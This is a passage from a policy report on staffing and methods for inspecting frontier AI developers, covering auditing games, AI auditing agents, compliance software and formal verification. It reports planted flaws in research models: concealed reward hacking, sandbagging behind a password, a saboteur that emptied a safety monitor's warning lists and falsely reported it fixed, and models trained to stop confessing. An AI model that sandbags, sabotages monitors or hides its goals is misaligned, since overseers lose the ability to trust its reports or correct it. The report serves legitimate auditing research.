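### How many inspectors the covered companies need

The staffing formula from the first section gives a rough estimate, assuming that the law covers six developers, each developer releases six versions a year, an inspector works 44 weeks a year, and a team of 12 works full time on each inspection. Only the release rate comes from an observed case. On these assumptions, a three-week inspection takes 36 person-weeks, and a 13-week inspection takes 156.

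| What the inspectors examine | Staff if each inspection lasts three weeks | Staff if each lasts 13 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Each of six developers once a year, as in Illinois | 5 | 21 |
| Every version from six developers | 29 | 128 |
| Each of 20 developers once a year | 16 | 71 |

These figures are averages, but auditors work in whole teams. One team of 12 could finish six three-week audits in 18 weeks. If each audit took 13 weeks, a team could finish only three in a year, so six developers would need two teams, or 24 people. If all six developers wanted their audits in the same months, the audits would need six teams, or 72 people. Inspecting every version for 13 weeks would take twelve teams, or 144 people.

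The longer inspection seems feasible for an annual audit of procedures. Inspecting every version this way would require more than four times as many staff as the shorter inspection. Their work would be useful only if they could start before release, because the inspection takes 13 weeks and a new version comes out every 60 days.

A public inspectorate would also need staff who are not inspectors. The FDA's device office has about three and a half times as many staff as its application reviews require. At the same ratio, an inspectorate with 29 inspectors would have about 100 staff in total, and one with 128 inspectors would have about 440.

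An inspectorate's workload depends as much on the thresholds as on the length of an inspection. The EU's original Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, a tenth of the Illinois figure, and it has no revenue threshold. According to the National Law Review, cheaper computing may bring more companies under the Illinois law as well. A regulator could limit the number of companies covered by raising the threshold over time, but it would then exempt models that it had considered dangerous enough to audit a few years before.

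### How supervisors watch large banks

Bank inspectors work continuously rather than starting afresh with each new product. In 2014 the US Federal Reserve had a dedicated team of 15 to 20 people for each of the eight largest bank holding companies, or 120 to 160 people in all. The teams spend most of their time reading the daily, weekly, monthly and quarterly figures that large banks send them on their business, risks and internal controls. They also meet the bank's managers regularly and pick a few subjects each year to examine in depth.

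The Federal Reserve mainly checks whether a bank manages its own risks well, which is roughly what Illinois will ask of an auditor. But when something seems wrong, Fed supervisors can demand the underlying data, question the staff responsible and decide what to look at next. An auditor who comes once a year with a list of legal duties has less freedom to do this.

Some financial supervision is automated. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body that the US securities regulator oversees, collects reports of trades across American securities markets and uses algorithms to search them for signs of manipulation. This works because every firm reports trades in the same form. An AI developer could report some things the same way, such as how often its monitors raised an alarm, when it changed a filter, or how much computing power it used for training. A supervisor could learn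 from such reports within a day that something had changed. The reports would help much less in deciding whether the change was dangerous, because AI has no widely accepted measure of risk like the ones banks use for possible losses.

Six teams of 15 to 20 would need 90 to 120 people and give each developer 660 to 880 person-weeks of supervision a year. That is three to four times the 216 person-weeks needed to inspect each of a developer's six versions for three weeks, and a little less than the 936 needed to inspect each for 13 weeks. But the supervisors would already know the company when a new version appeared, and they could examine that version during training. METR's team of six at Anthropic provides about 264 person-weeks a year.

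Supervisors don't necessarily need to be based at the companies they oversee. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, an American bank regulator, stations examiners inside large banks, but British regulators generally don't. AI developers could send most records to the inspectors' office, though examining a model's weights on the developer's premises would be safer than sending out a copy that someone might steal.

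### How bank supervision has failed

Before the 2008 financial crisis, supervisors looked closely at individual banks but paid too little attention to how losses could spread between them. They later introduced stress tests, which estimate how banks would cope with the same severe downturn, and examined more subjects across several banks at once. An AI inspectorate would need similar checks across developers. Otherwise, six teams might each find one developer's coding agent acceptable without anyone testing what happens when agents from different companies work on the same software.

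An inspectorate also has to get the problems it finds fixed. After Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, the Federal Reserve concluded in a review that its supervisors had not fully understood how vulnerable the bank was and had not made it fix known problems quickly enough. The bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed. More inspectors might not have saved it, since the existing ones already had many findings to act on.

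Supervisors can also become too close to the companies they supervise. A bank supervisor who hopes for a much better paid job at the bank may be reluctant to annoy it, and one who spends years among its staff may come to see risks as they do. Much of the work is confidential, so outsiders can't easily tell when this has happened. The legal scholar Peter Wills, who proposes similar supervision for frontier AI, lists remedies from banking, such as moving supervisors to another company at least every five years and making them wait several years before working for a company they supervised.

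These remedies are harder to use where few people have the skills. A long waiting period could put off the researchers an inspectorate most needs, because a handful of developers offer most of the jobs in their field. Five years is a long posting when models change every two months. Rotation after one or two years might suit AI better, but each new team would need time to learn the company's systems. Even 20 supervisors rely on thousands of employees to select and explain what they see. A few managers could hide a secret agreement from them, though hiding it from an annual auditor would be easier.

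### The case against inspecting frontier development

Steven Koonin, a physicist and former under secretary at the US Department of Energy, doubts that governments can control how developers build frontier models. He accepts that countries can regulate the use of AI within their borders, but argues that development is harder to control because researchers publish the methods, anyone can buy the computing power, and satellites and seismographs can't detect a training run. A company training a model with 70 billion weights on rented computers looks from outside like one forecasting the weather.

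Koonin also thinks a safety test before release is unlikely to work, since the risks are so varied and the technology changes so fast. He considers bank-style supervision a more thoughtful proposal, but thinks supervisors would have less power over AI companies than over banks, which can't operate without a charter, deposit insurance and access to the central bank. An AI company that disliked its supervisors could move abroad, spread its work over several countries or publish its models for anyone to run.

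His other concern is national advantage. Countries tend to break agreements that require large sacrifices, and AI brings military as well as economic power. Open societies would comply visibly, while secretive governments could ignore the rules. He calls rules that slow only Western developers "strategic abdication dressed in the language of precaution".

Koonin is right that no domestic inspector can stop a foreign government from training a model in secret. But the laws in Illinois and the EU have a narrower purpose, and his example of the rented computers is too small for it. By a common estimate, training takes about six calculations per weight for each fragment of text. A model with 70 billion weights that learns from 15 trillion fragments takes about 6 × 10^24 calculations, a sixteenth of the Illinois threshold of 10^26. Reaching that threshold in three months would take roughly 32,000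 chips that each do 400 trillion useful calculations a second. A company that rents or owns that many is easy to find because it has suppliers, a large electricity bill and, if the audit rule covers it, more than $500 million in revenue.

Moving abroad would also help a company less than Koonin suggests. The EU's rules apply to models that companies offer in Europe, wherever they train them, and Illinois requires an annual filing from any large developer that deploys a frontier model there. To avoid these rules, a company would have to give up its customers in those places. Control over access to a large market gives regulators less leverage than control over a bank's charter, and the small fines in Illinois weaken that leverage further, but a developer could lose a lot of revenue if the EU had its model withdrawn.

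How much inspection weakens a country's advantage in AI depends on the kind of inspection. At the present pace of releases, a compulsory 13-week wait before each one would put a developer more than one version behind foreign competitors that didn't have to wait. An annual audit of records needn't delay any release. Its main drawbacks are the staff time it takes and the risk that an outsider leaks technical secrets, which developers can reduce by giving auditors access on the premises. If six developers paid for 120 supervisors at $300,000 each, they would spend $36 million a year in total, less than 1.2% of their combined revenue if each earns more than $500 million.

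Koonin sees merit in a version of the bank examiner. He recommends that developers in the United States keep detailed records of their models' abilities, safety tests and incidents, and open them confidentially to a government body. His proposal goes further than the Illinois law by letting that body require remedies before a problem becomes a public crisis. He also warns that such duties can turn into paperwork that meets the rule without protecting anyone.

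If small models keep catching up with large ones, a company below both Illinois thresholds may eventually build something as dangerous as the models that auditors cover now. Once anyone publishes the weights, inspectors can test the model freely, but no authority can recall the copies. An inspection that finishes after release can still warn people and help them prepare defences, but it comes too late to keep the model private.

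## Trials of finding hidden flaws, and inspection by AI

The staff estimates in the last section assume that inspectors with enough time will find a model's flaws. Ordinary inspections can't test that assumption, because nobody knows how many flaws the inspectors missed. Researchers can test it with an auditing game, in which they plant a flaw in a model and see whether people who don't know what the flaw is can find it.

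### The first auditing game

Marks and colleagues at Anthropic proposed the method in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a language model to pursue reward hacking (exploiting weaknesses in the way developers score a model) and to conceal this aim. According to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), four teams of researchers investigated the model without knowing the aim, and three discovered it.

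One technique from that work needs no access to the model's internals. The tester has the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply. A model that has learned to conceal information in its replies as an assistant may reveal it when writing as the user.

Anthropic later had AI agents play the same game, and two other kinds of tool were key. Interpretability tools translate a network's internal activity into something an inspector can read. Semantic search finds training documents by meaning, so an inspector doesn't have to guess their exact words. In one example, an agent used interpretability to hypothesize that a model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed it by talking to the model. This is some evidence for giving inspectors the weights and the training data as well as a chat window.

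The game involved only one flaw and no sound models for comparison, so it couldn't measure how often inspectors would report a flaw in a sound model. Each team can also play only once, because knowing the answer would make a second attempt an unfair test of the method.

### Inspectors who accused the sound models

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) included models that did not sandbag. Sandbagging models conceal their true abilities during a test, which could lead a regulator to treat a dangerous model as a weak one. At AISI, one team prepared five models. Two underperformed on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password, which let the experimenters prove that the ability was there. The other three performed normally but could have harmless oddities, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives.

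A second team of three or four people had 160 person-hours to decide which of the five models were sandbagging. It could read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes, but it couldn't retrain the models. The team judged only one model correctly, flagging all three sound models and missing one of the two sandbaggers. Tossing a coin would have got two or three right on average. According to *Auditing Games for Sandbagging [paper]*, a commentary on the game, the team was more than 90% confident that each sound model was sandbagging. It gave the sandbagger it missed a 25% probability of sandbagging and called it "the only model that should be deployed".

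The transcripts contained no obvious sign of sandbagging, while the harmless oddities looked suspicious. Probes did better, and correctly indicated deception in one sandbagging model across many tests. But they flagged the oddities too, and the team couldn't tell which positive results to trust.

In a second phase, the team had another 80 person-hours and permission to retrain the models. Training on a single correct answer to a test question restored the full performance of every sandbagging model, which exposed the one the team had missed. But models that weren't sandbagging sometimes improved too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been holding back, and the team still judged only two of the five correctly.

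Retraining a model may be enough to check some rules. An inspector who wants to know how much a model could help a hacker can retrain it and measure the result without determining whether it was sandbagging before. But retraining requires someone to supply a correct answer, which is difficult for open-ended tasks. The AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* adds that the more promising methods need deeper access than outside evaluators often get.

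The game took 240 person-hours, or 48 for each model, which is less than half the time the FDA spends on an average 510(k) review. Haste may not explain the result, because the two teams tried further methods together after the game, knowing the answers, and found no strong evidence that any of them would have won it. The trial had only one team of inspectors and a few models, so it can't give a reliable error rate. It does show that a careful inspection can do worse than chance when someone has designed the models to mislead the inspectors.

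### Handing the search to AI agents

Human audits take a lot of researchers' time. In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* described three AI agents that do parts of the work. Unlike a person, an agent can also repeat the same auditing game with no memory of earlier attempts, as often as the experimenters like.

The first agent played Marks and colleagues' game with chat, data search and interpretability tools. Under realistic conditions it found the hidden goal in 13% of its attempts. It often failed because it fixed on an early idea and stopped looking for others. When Anthropic ran many copies in parallel and combined their findings, the rate rose to 42%. Even this rate may overstate the agent's ability, since Anthropic had used the same game to develop it.

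If each attempt had a 13% chance of success and the attempts were independent, 22 attempts would give a 95% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.87^22). The attempts probably aren't independent, because copies of one model are likely to make the same mistakes. Even if one succeeded, somebody would still have to recognise the correct report among the 22.

The second agent writes a test for a behaviour that a researcher has named, which is easier than the first agent's job because the agent is told what to look for. In 88% of runs, its tests could distinguish models with the planted behaviour from models without it. The third agent holds hundreds of conversations in parallel and looks for anything worrying. It found seven of ten planted behaviours, but a person had to go through the many transcripts it marked as potentially concerning. Ten behaviours are also too few for a precise estimate,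 and the 95% confidence interval is about 35% to 93%.

Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) introduced a free tool that lets other people run this kind of search. A researcher writes a short instruction, for example to pose as a hospital administrator and see whether the tested model disables a monitoring system. An auditor model then invents the setting, plays the user, simulates the tools and adapts to the tested model's answers. A judge model scores the conversation on 36 scales, such as deception of the user, so a researcher can start with the worst cases. In one comparison, Anthropic's researchers took about 15 minutes to rebuild a test that had taken them more than an afternoon.

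Anthropic has used Petri on every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, and reports that AISI made the tool a major part of its tests of whether models would sabotage AI research. In May 2026 Anthropic handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a non-profit (Mitchell 2026, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*). This gives outsiders more reason to trust the software, but its auditor and judge may still be models from the companies under inspection.

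### Three saboteurs in two hours

The best result for AI-assisted inspection comes from Anthropic's own staff. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage work at Anthropic. One of them, when asked to repair a safety monitor that kept crashing, emptied the monitor's lists of warning signs and reported that the monitor was working again. The researchers did not train the saboteurs to make such acts hard to detect. They added two models with no sabotage training and ran Petri on all five with the settings Anthropic uses before a release, producing about 2,100 conversations.

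Sam Bowman, who has a similar role in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to identify which of the five models were saboteurs. He classified all five correctly, putting the chance of sabotage above 97% for the three saboteurs and below 50% for the other two.

The agent alone would have caught only one of the three. Its scores for individual conversations were almost always correct, but the evidence disappeared when it averaged and summarised them. If ten conversations in 2,000 contain blatant sabotage and score 10, while the rest average 3, the overall average is only 3.035. Bowman found most of the evidence by reading the highest-scoring conversations himself. Reading all 2,100 at a minute each would have taken him 35 hours, so the agent saved a lot of time even though its conclusion was wrong for two models.

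The agent struggled partly because the two models that were not saboteurs also misbehaved more than the commercial version of Claude. All three saboteurs' scores would have stood out against that version's.

Two hours is far less than the 240 person-hours of the sandbagging game, but these saboteurs were much easier to catch. Treutlein and colleagues say that a model whose sabotage looked like honest mistakes would be much harder to find. Inspectors might have to compare its average performance over many tasks, and Anthropic's agents don't yet do this well.

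### Fifty-six flawed models

Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, because a handful of models would be too few to show which tools help an inspector most. The behaviours include flattering every user, subtly favouring Russia's interests in discussions of policy, and giving Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback while treating everyone else normally.

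Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour in two ways, by training a model on conversations that demonstrated it or on documents that described it. They then used two methods, one stronger than the other, to train the models not to confess. Before this step, models trained on documents confessed in response to about 51% of test prompts, and models trained on conversations to about 9%. After the stronger training, the rates fell to about 2% and 1%, respectively.

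The inspector was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It worked until it had written 25,000 tokens (fragments of text) and then made ten guesses. A run counted as a success if any guess was right. The researchers tried 13 sets of tools 16 times on each inspected model, for a total of 11,648 inspections. The table gives some of the results.

| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | How it works | Successful runs |
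|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The agent asks questions and gives instructions | 35.5% |
| Text completion | The model continues raw text, outside its role as an assistant | 58.0% |
| User sampling | The model writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Prefilling | The model has to continue an answer that the tool has begun | 51.6% |
| Petri's results | The agent reads 50 conversations from Petri's standard scenarios | 30.9% |
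| Honesty steering | The tool shifts the model's internal activity towards that of honest answers | 22.3% |

A second AI model generated a varied set of prompts for text completion, user sampling and prefilling. When the agent had to write its own prompts, these tools were no better than chat, with success rates of about 35%. The agent often neglected them, and in two-thirds of the runs that offered text completion, it never used that tool.

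The researchers measured the work in tokens and runs. At an assumed price of $5 per million tokens, the text the agent wrote would cost about 13 cents a run, or $2 for 16 runs. Reading the tools' output and running the inspected model would add to this, but the total would be far less than the $300,000 or more for a level 1 audit. A regulator could afford to repeat such a search after every change to a filter.

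White-box tools did less well than Anthropic's earlier game suggested. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from documents and received the weaker training against confession. After the stronger training, the agent did slightly worse with them. On the hardest models, which had learned from conversations and received the stronger training, the average success rate across all tools was 22.2%, and no tool beat plain chat by more than about two percentage points.

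Results varied a lot between cases. One group of models was sceptical about AI regulation when the conversation turned to specific laws. With chat alone, the agent noticed this in one run out of 16. With a sparse autoencoder, which separates a network's activity into recognisable themes, the agent saw themes such as government regulation and succeeded in eight runs. With an "activation oracle", a model trained to describe another model's activity in words, it succeeded in 14. No white-box tool revealed the favouritism towards Anthropic's researchers. User sampling did, because the models wrote messages from people who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent learned from these whom to impersonate.

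Marks and colleagues also used training documents to plant their flaw. Such documents may leave traces that are unusually easy to detect with interpretability tools, which would help explain why the tools mattered so much in the first game. White-box access is still useful, because in the sandbagging game probes worked better than any method based on outputs alone. An inspector probably needs both white-box and output-based methods, since nobody knows beforehand which kind of flaw a model has.

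The agents also failed to use good evidence. Petri's summaries described one model as growing more and more enthusiastic during a conversation, which was the planted behaviour, but agents took it for flattery. Honesty steering made models admit to faults they didn't have, and the agents wasted time following these up. The study can't be used to estimate how often an inspector would wrongly condemn a model, because all 56 models had a planted behaviour and a run could count as a success even if nine of its ten guesses were wrong. A real inspector who made ten accusations to get one right would soon lose the confidence of companies and courts.

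### From planted flaws to real ones

Inspectors of a real model look for flaws that nobody planted, which could be easier or harder to find than planted ones. Planting a behaviour through brief extra training changes a small part of what the network represents, while a flaw that developed gradually over all of training might be more widely spread and leave fewer traces. But the experimenters in the sandbagging game chose and trained their models to defeat the inspectors, and a flaw that arose by accident would not be designed to do that. If a model sandbagged without anyone training it to, its written reasoning might also reveal this.

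Planted flaws aren't always as clear as their makers intend, either. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models for use in testing a new detection method. To qualify, a model had to show its planted behaviour in more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than Qwen3-14B, an ordinary model used for comparison. Seven passed, and the new method, which involves retraining, worked on all of them. AuditBench's main results come from the larger Llama models, which the check may not have covered. Even so, when an agent misses a behaviour that a model hardly ever shows, the failure may be partly due to the benchmark.

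Agents have also found flaws that nobody planted. Anthropic has published several notable behaviours that its agents found in the Claude 4 models. Researchers using Petri found that models acting as agents inside an invented company sometimes tried to report it to outsiders for explicitly harmless acts, such as dumping clean water into the sea. These findings show that the method works outside the games, but they don't give a success rate, because nobody knows how many flaws the agents missed.

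Evaluation awareness makes the comparison with real use even harder. Petri's simulated users wrote the word "curious" 233 times as often as real people do, which a capable model might notice. More realistic scenarios in Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) reduced signs of evaluation awareness in Claude models by a median of 47%, but many remained.

### An inspector that runs all the time

The agents so far look for dangerous behaviour, but a legal inspection also has to check documents, data, logs and human oversight. The continuous compliance software that Marino and Lane propose would do all of this. An "Inspector" decides whether the system complies with the law and, if it doesn't, which rule it breaks and where. A "Mechanic" then repairs the fault, for instance by removing errors from a dataset, retraining the model or correcting the documentation. The two repeat this cycle until the Inspector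 finds no violation. If they can't remove every violation, the software might pause the AI system.

The Inspector's information must be comprehensive, current and attestable. The Inspector can't find errors in training data it never sees, and its answers may be wrong if the settings have changed since the information was collected. Attestable means that someone can verify the information even when it comes from a supplier who won't reveal the original. For a hiring program built on another company's language model, the Inspector would need proof of how the supplier had trained the model and which version was in use. Marino and Lane call the first two conditions technically feasible but laborious. Verifying what a supplier keeps secret is still an open research problem.

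If all this worked, it would greatly reduce the inspection time T. With the combined revision interval of about 11 days from the earlier example, a one-day check would have a 91% chance of still being up to date when delivered, compared with 15% for a three-week audit.

Marino and Lane also want few delays and few errors. They consider passing a system that breaks the law the worst error, and they equate avoiding it with high precision, meaning that a large share of "compliant" verdicts are correct. But if 900 of 1,000 systems comply, an Inspector that approved all 1,000 would have a precision of 90% and catch none of the 100 violations. A regulator should therefore ask what share of the violations an automated inspector finds, a figure that tests with planted flaws can supply.

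Marino and Lane propose to measure this with a collection of snapshots of complete AI systems, some of which break known rules. Human experts would record the correct verdict for each. The experts may disagree, as the health inspectors in Guha and colleagues' example did, and Marino and Lane accept that grey areas in the law would make their approach less useful. They also acknowledge that some legal requirements, such as explainability, have no agreed measure yet, with or without software. Existing tools either read documents or test models and datasets, and none yet combines the two to examine a whole system.

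Repeating the repair cycle can also let a faulty system pass inspection. If an Inspector has an independent 10% chance of overlooking a violation on each attempt, and the Mechanic makes five repairs that don't fix it, the system has a 41% chance (1 − 0.9^5) of passing at least once. Retraining a model until it passes could be worse, because it may teach the model to satisfy the Inspector without fixing the violation. AuditBench shows how this can happen. Training models not to confess almost eliminated their confessions, but the models kept the behaviours they had stopped confessing to.

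Marino and Lane suggest that a regulator or auditor could own the Inspector while the company owned the Mechanic. This would help if the company couldn't consult the Inspector as often as it liked, and if the regulator held back some tests for a final check.

### Making duties depend on the cost of compliance

The Institute for Law and AI, a research organisation, proposes making the start of new duties depend on a fall in compliance costs. A legislature could pass a demanding rule now and let it take effect once software had made compliance affordable. This would answer part of the complaint about the cost of the EU's AI Act.

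Low cost alone would be a poor trigger for the duty. An automated check can be cheap because it is efficient or because it misses most of what matters. The agent in AuditBench was cheap, but it was wrong in most of its runs with chat alone. A better trigger would also require the software to find a stated share of planted violations, with a limit on false alarms. Somebody independent would have to run that trial, since developers who wanted to postpone the duty would have a reason to keep compliance looking expensive.

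### Who inspects the inspecting model

AI inspectors have faults of their own. When Anthropic tried five models as Petri's auditor and judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro confused its role with that of the model under inspection about 10% of the time. OpenAI's o4-mini tended to give either the lowest or the highest score, and systematically underrated worrying conversations. There was slight evidence that some judges favoured models from their own family. For example, GPT-5 gave OpenAI's models better marks for behaviour than other judges did.

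Shared blind spots could do more damage than favouritism. If two inspectors each miss 20% of flaws independently, only 4% of flaws get past both. If both run on the same model and miss the same flaws, the second finds nothing new. Butler and Finelli described this weakness in voting between separately written programs. Using models from several developers should help, although many developers train on similar text and copy each other's methods.

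Deliberate deception by the inspecting model is a more speculative concern. Anthropic already uses Claude models to help assess new Claude models, so a model disposed to sabotage the company might conceal the same disposition in its successor. Treutlein and colleagues ran their trial partly because of this possibility. Having a person read the raw transcripts is a partial defence, as long as the inspecting model doesn't choose which ones the person sees.

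Inspectors could also keep testing the tool with planted flaws. To show with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 10% of flaws of a certain kind, they would need to plant 29 of them, and the tool would have to find them all. The result would apply only to flaws like the planted ones and to that version of the tool, so inspectors would have to repeat the trial whenever a developer replaced the model inside it. Repeating a trial is much easier with an AI tool than with human teams, because the new version hasn't seen the answers unless they were in its training data.

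### Work that software can't shorten

People still do several parts of these inspections. Petri's developers found that current models were poor at inventing realistic scenarios from scratch, but good at varying a person's idea. Human red-teamers, who attack a system to find its weaknesses, may think of something no model would try. A law may also require a named person to take responsibility for the verdict, and that person needs time to understand the evidence.

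The slowest stage then determines how long the inspection takes. If software could do 60 days of a 90-day inspection in one day, the inspection would still take 31 days, and its finding would cover 48% of the life of a version that lasts 60 days. To cover 90%, people would have to finish their part in five days. More staff might make that possible, at least for reading transcripts and trying attacks.

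Some checks require waiting, which more staff can't shorten. For example, drivers may take months to become careless with a system they have learned to trust, and an inspector who wants to measure this has to wait that long. A simulated driver could be ready in minutes, but someone would first have to show that it grows careless in the same way as a real one.

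## Mathematical proof of software and neural networks

A mathematical proof covers every case its assumptions allow, including failures too rare to find by testing, so it is the most thorough inspection available for any property that people can define precisely. The best evidence of how much time and staff a proof takes comes from seL4, a small operating-system kernel that researchers in Australia finished proving correct in 2009.

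### The price of proving seL4 correct

A kernel is the part of an operating system with unrestricted access to the hardware, so a mistake in it can undermine every program on the machine. The seL4 kernel has only 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code. Its device drivers run as ordinary programs outside the kernel.

In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) describe writing an abstract specification of what an operating-system kernel should do, a more detailed specification that a computer can run, and the kernel itself in C. They proved that the C program does only what the detailed specification allows, which in turn allows only what the abstract one does. If the proof's assumptions hold, the kernel can't crash or enter an infinite loop, and no malformed request from another program can subvert it.

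The team used Isabelle, a program that checks every logical step of a proof. The proof is 200,000 lines long, including its libraries. Trustworthy Systems, the research group that publishes the project's work, says a printout would be about half a metre thick. Proofs of this kind are normally much longer than the code they verify. According to *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026), CompCert, a C compiler with its own correctness proof, has more than five lines of proof for every line of compiler.

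The proof of the seL4 kernel took about 20 person-years. Nine went into tools and methods that other projects could reuse, and 11 went into work specific to seL4. Designing and programming the kernel took only 2.2 person-years. *Fast, Secure, Adaptable* (2025) puts the cost at $350 per line of code, or about $3 million, and describes this as too much for most systems. Klein and colleagues expected a proof of a second, similar kernel to take six person-years.

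Students' use of the kernel and an attempt to move it to another processor had revealed 16 defects in the C code, and the proof revealed another 144. Many were simple typing errors, but some could have crashed the kernel or created security holes. Heiser (2009) counts about 300 more in the design and the specification.

The 2009 proof assumed that the compiler, the assembly code, the start-up code and the hardware all worked correctly. Later work removed some of these assumptions. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, by Klein, Andronick and colleagues, describes a proof that the machine code matches the C program, so users no longer have to trust the compiler. It also describes proofs that the kernel enforces access rights and controls the flow of information. A different processor needs its own proofs, and the seL4 Foundation reports that the company Proofcraft has completed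 the proof of confidentiality for 64-bit Arm chips.

No proof can show that the specification describes what users want. Klein and colleagues concede this, but point out that their abstract specification is a third the size of the C code and much easier to reason about. Even a perfect kernel would not have prevented the accidents in Anthropic's cyber evaluations, where a supposedly isolated test environment had an internet connection, because the kernel would have handled the traffic as specified.

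### Proving it again after a change

Klein and colleagues changed seL4 several times during the project and recorded how much of the proof they had to redo.

| Change | Work to design and program it | Work to prove the kernel again |
|---|---|---|
| Small optimisations with no visible effect | Not stated | Low, roughly in proportion to the change |
| A new request that combines existing ones | One day | Less than one person-week |
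| Interrupts, memory page tables and address spaces | Several person-months | 1.5 to 2 person-years |
| Single-use permissions to reply to a message | Not stated | About one person-year |

The reply permissions affected less than 5% of the code, but they invalidated several facts that the rest of the proof relied on. Repairing the proof took a person-year, or 17% of the original effort. Four people who divided that work perfectly would need 13 weeks, which is longer than the 60 days between Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5.

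A proof makes it easier to see what a change has affected. The proof assistant Isabelle can recheck the old proof and stop at the steps that no longer work. Developers also don't have to change verified code to fix programming errors, which is a common reason for changing other software.

An seL4 developer wrote on the project's mailing list that updating the proof is significant work, but that the team expects to keep up. Some experimental features have waited a long time because they aren't ready for verification. The team therefore keeps its proof current partly by choosing changes that suit the proof, which would be difficult for a company racing to release a better product.

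Larger systems take disproportionately more work to verify. *QED at Large* (2020), a survey of verified software, cites studies of seL4 which found that effort grows in proportion to the length of the proof, and that proof length grows with the square of the size of the property. On that basis, a specification ten times as long as seL4's would take 100 times the work, or 1,100 person-years instead of 11. Heiser (2026) calculates that dividing a system into k equal modules could reduce the work to 1/k, so ten modules would bring the total down to 110 person-years. Heiser calls this highly optimistic, because the modules' specifications would almost certainly be longer in total than a single specification. seL4 itself could not be divided this way because its functions depend on one another too much.

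### How to prove something about a neural network

A neural network performs simple arithmetic, so an inspector can write down exactly what it calculates. The difficulty is the number of cases. Many networks contain ReLU units, which leave a positive number unchanged and replace a negative one with zero. In symbols, ReLU(z) is the larger of z and 0. A tiny network with two such units might calculate

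f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1), for 0 ≤ x ≤ 2.

Suppose a rule forbids outputs above 1.5. The quickest method is interval arithmetic, which works out the range of each unit separately. The first unit's output lies between 0 and 2, and the second's lies between 0 and 1. The difference is at least 0 − 1 = −1 and at most 2 − 0 = 2, which doesn't prove that the output stays within the limit of 1.5.

The upper bound is too high because it combines an output of 2 from the first unit, which requires x = 2, with an output of 0 from the second, which requires x to be 1 or less. The inspector can avoid this by splitting the range at x = 1, where the second unit switches on:

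- From 0 to 1, the second unit gives 0, so f(x) = x, which lies between 0 and 1.
- From 1 to 2, the second unit gives x − 1, so f(x) = x − (x − 1) = 1.

The output never exceeds 1, so the network obeys the rule for every x in the range.

The first unit needed no split because x is never negative here. Each unit that could be on or off may double the number of cases, so n such units may require 2^n cases. Ten units could produce 1,024 cases, and 300 could produce about 2 × 10^90.

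Katz, Barrett and colleagues showed in *Reluplex* (2017) that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. Nobody has found a method that solves every case of an NP-complete problem quickly. A fast method for one of these problems would give a fast method for all of them, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. One such problem, 3-SAT, asks whether a set of switches can satisfy a list of conditions such as "A is on, B is off or C is on". Any 3-SAT problem can be turned into a ReLU network that breaks a given rule exactly when the problem has a solution, so a fast way to verify every ReLU network would also be a fast way to solve every 3-SAT problem.

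The result concerns the worst case, and good tools avoid most of the splitting. One way is to replace fixed ranges with bounds that depend on x. In the example, ReLU(x) equals x and ReLU(x − 1) is never less than x − 1, so f(x) is at most x − (x − 1) = 1, which proves the rule without splitting. The leading tools calculate such bounds first and split only where they are too loose.

### The 2026 verification competition

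*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports how 13 tools did on 3,618 questions about 553 networks. The time limits ranged from about 20 seconds to an hour per question. The table gives four examples.

| Network | Weights | What the tool has to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence filter for chatbots | About 4,000 | All points in a region around a sentence's rephrasings get the right label |
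| Aircraft collision avoidance | About 13,000 | The advice is acceptable across a range of flight situations |
| Two small image transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | The label stays the same if each pixel changes by up to 1/255 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | The label stays the same if one pixel, several or all of them change slightly |

The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track (94%), proving the property in 1,982 cases and finding a counterexample in 1,182. Once someone has trained a suitable network and stated the property, a proof can therefore take minutes of computing instead of years of work.

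The tools themselves contain errors. Eight of the 13 gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample, and the tool in fourth place did so 94 times. The organisers hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check. Rounding is another source of error, because many tools treat the network's arithmetic as exact, while the computer running the network rounds numbers.

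VGG-16 was the largest network in the competition. Llama 3.3 70B, the open model in the AuditBench trials, has about 500 times as many weights, and it is well behind the frontier. The gap is wider for the two image transformers, which use the same basic architecture as language models. Their designers deliberately gave them few layers because transformers are hard to verify, and Llama has nearly a million times as many weights. (Some of the image generators in the competition also use transformers and are larger, but the questions about them vary only five input numbers.)

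The questions are also much narrower than those in a safety law. A proof that small changes to one photograph don't affect its label doesn't cover any other photograph. The sentence filter comes closest to a rule for chatbots. One version recognises when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine, a question that a chatbot may be legally required to answer truthfully. But a language model first converts each sentence into 30 numbers, and the proof covers only the small network that classifies those numbers. A new way of asking could produce numbers outside the region the proof covers.

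Making a network easier to verify can make it less accurate. Researchers trained image classifiers so that a tool could prove that small changes to an image wouldn't alter the label. One classifier that had to tolerate changes of 2/255 in each pixel labelled 84% of test images correctly, and the verification tool α,β-CROWN could prove that the label would hold for 66%. When the same type of network had to tolerate changes of 8/255, these figures fell to about 57% and 35%.

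### Guaranteed safe AI

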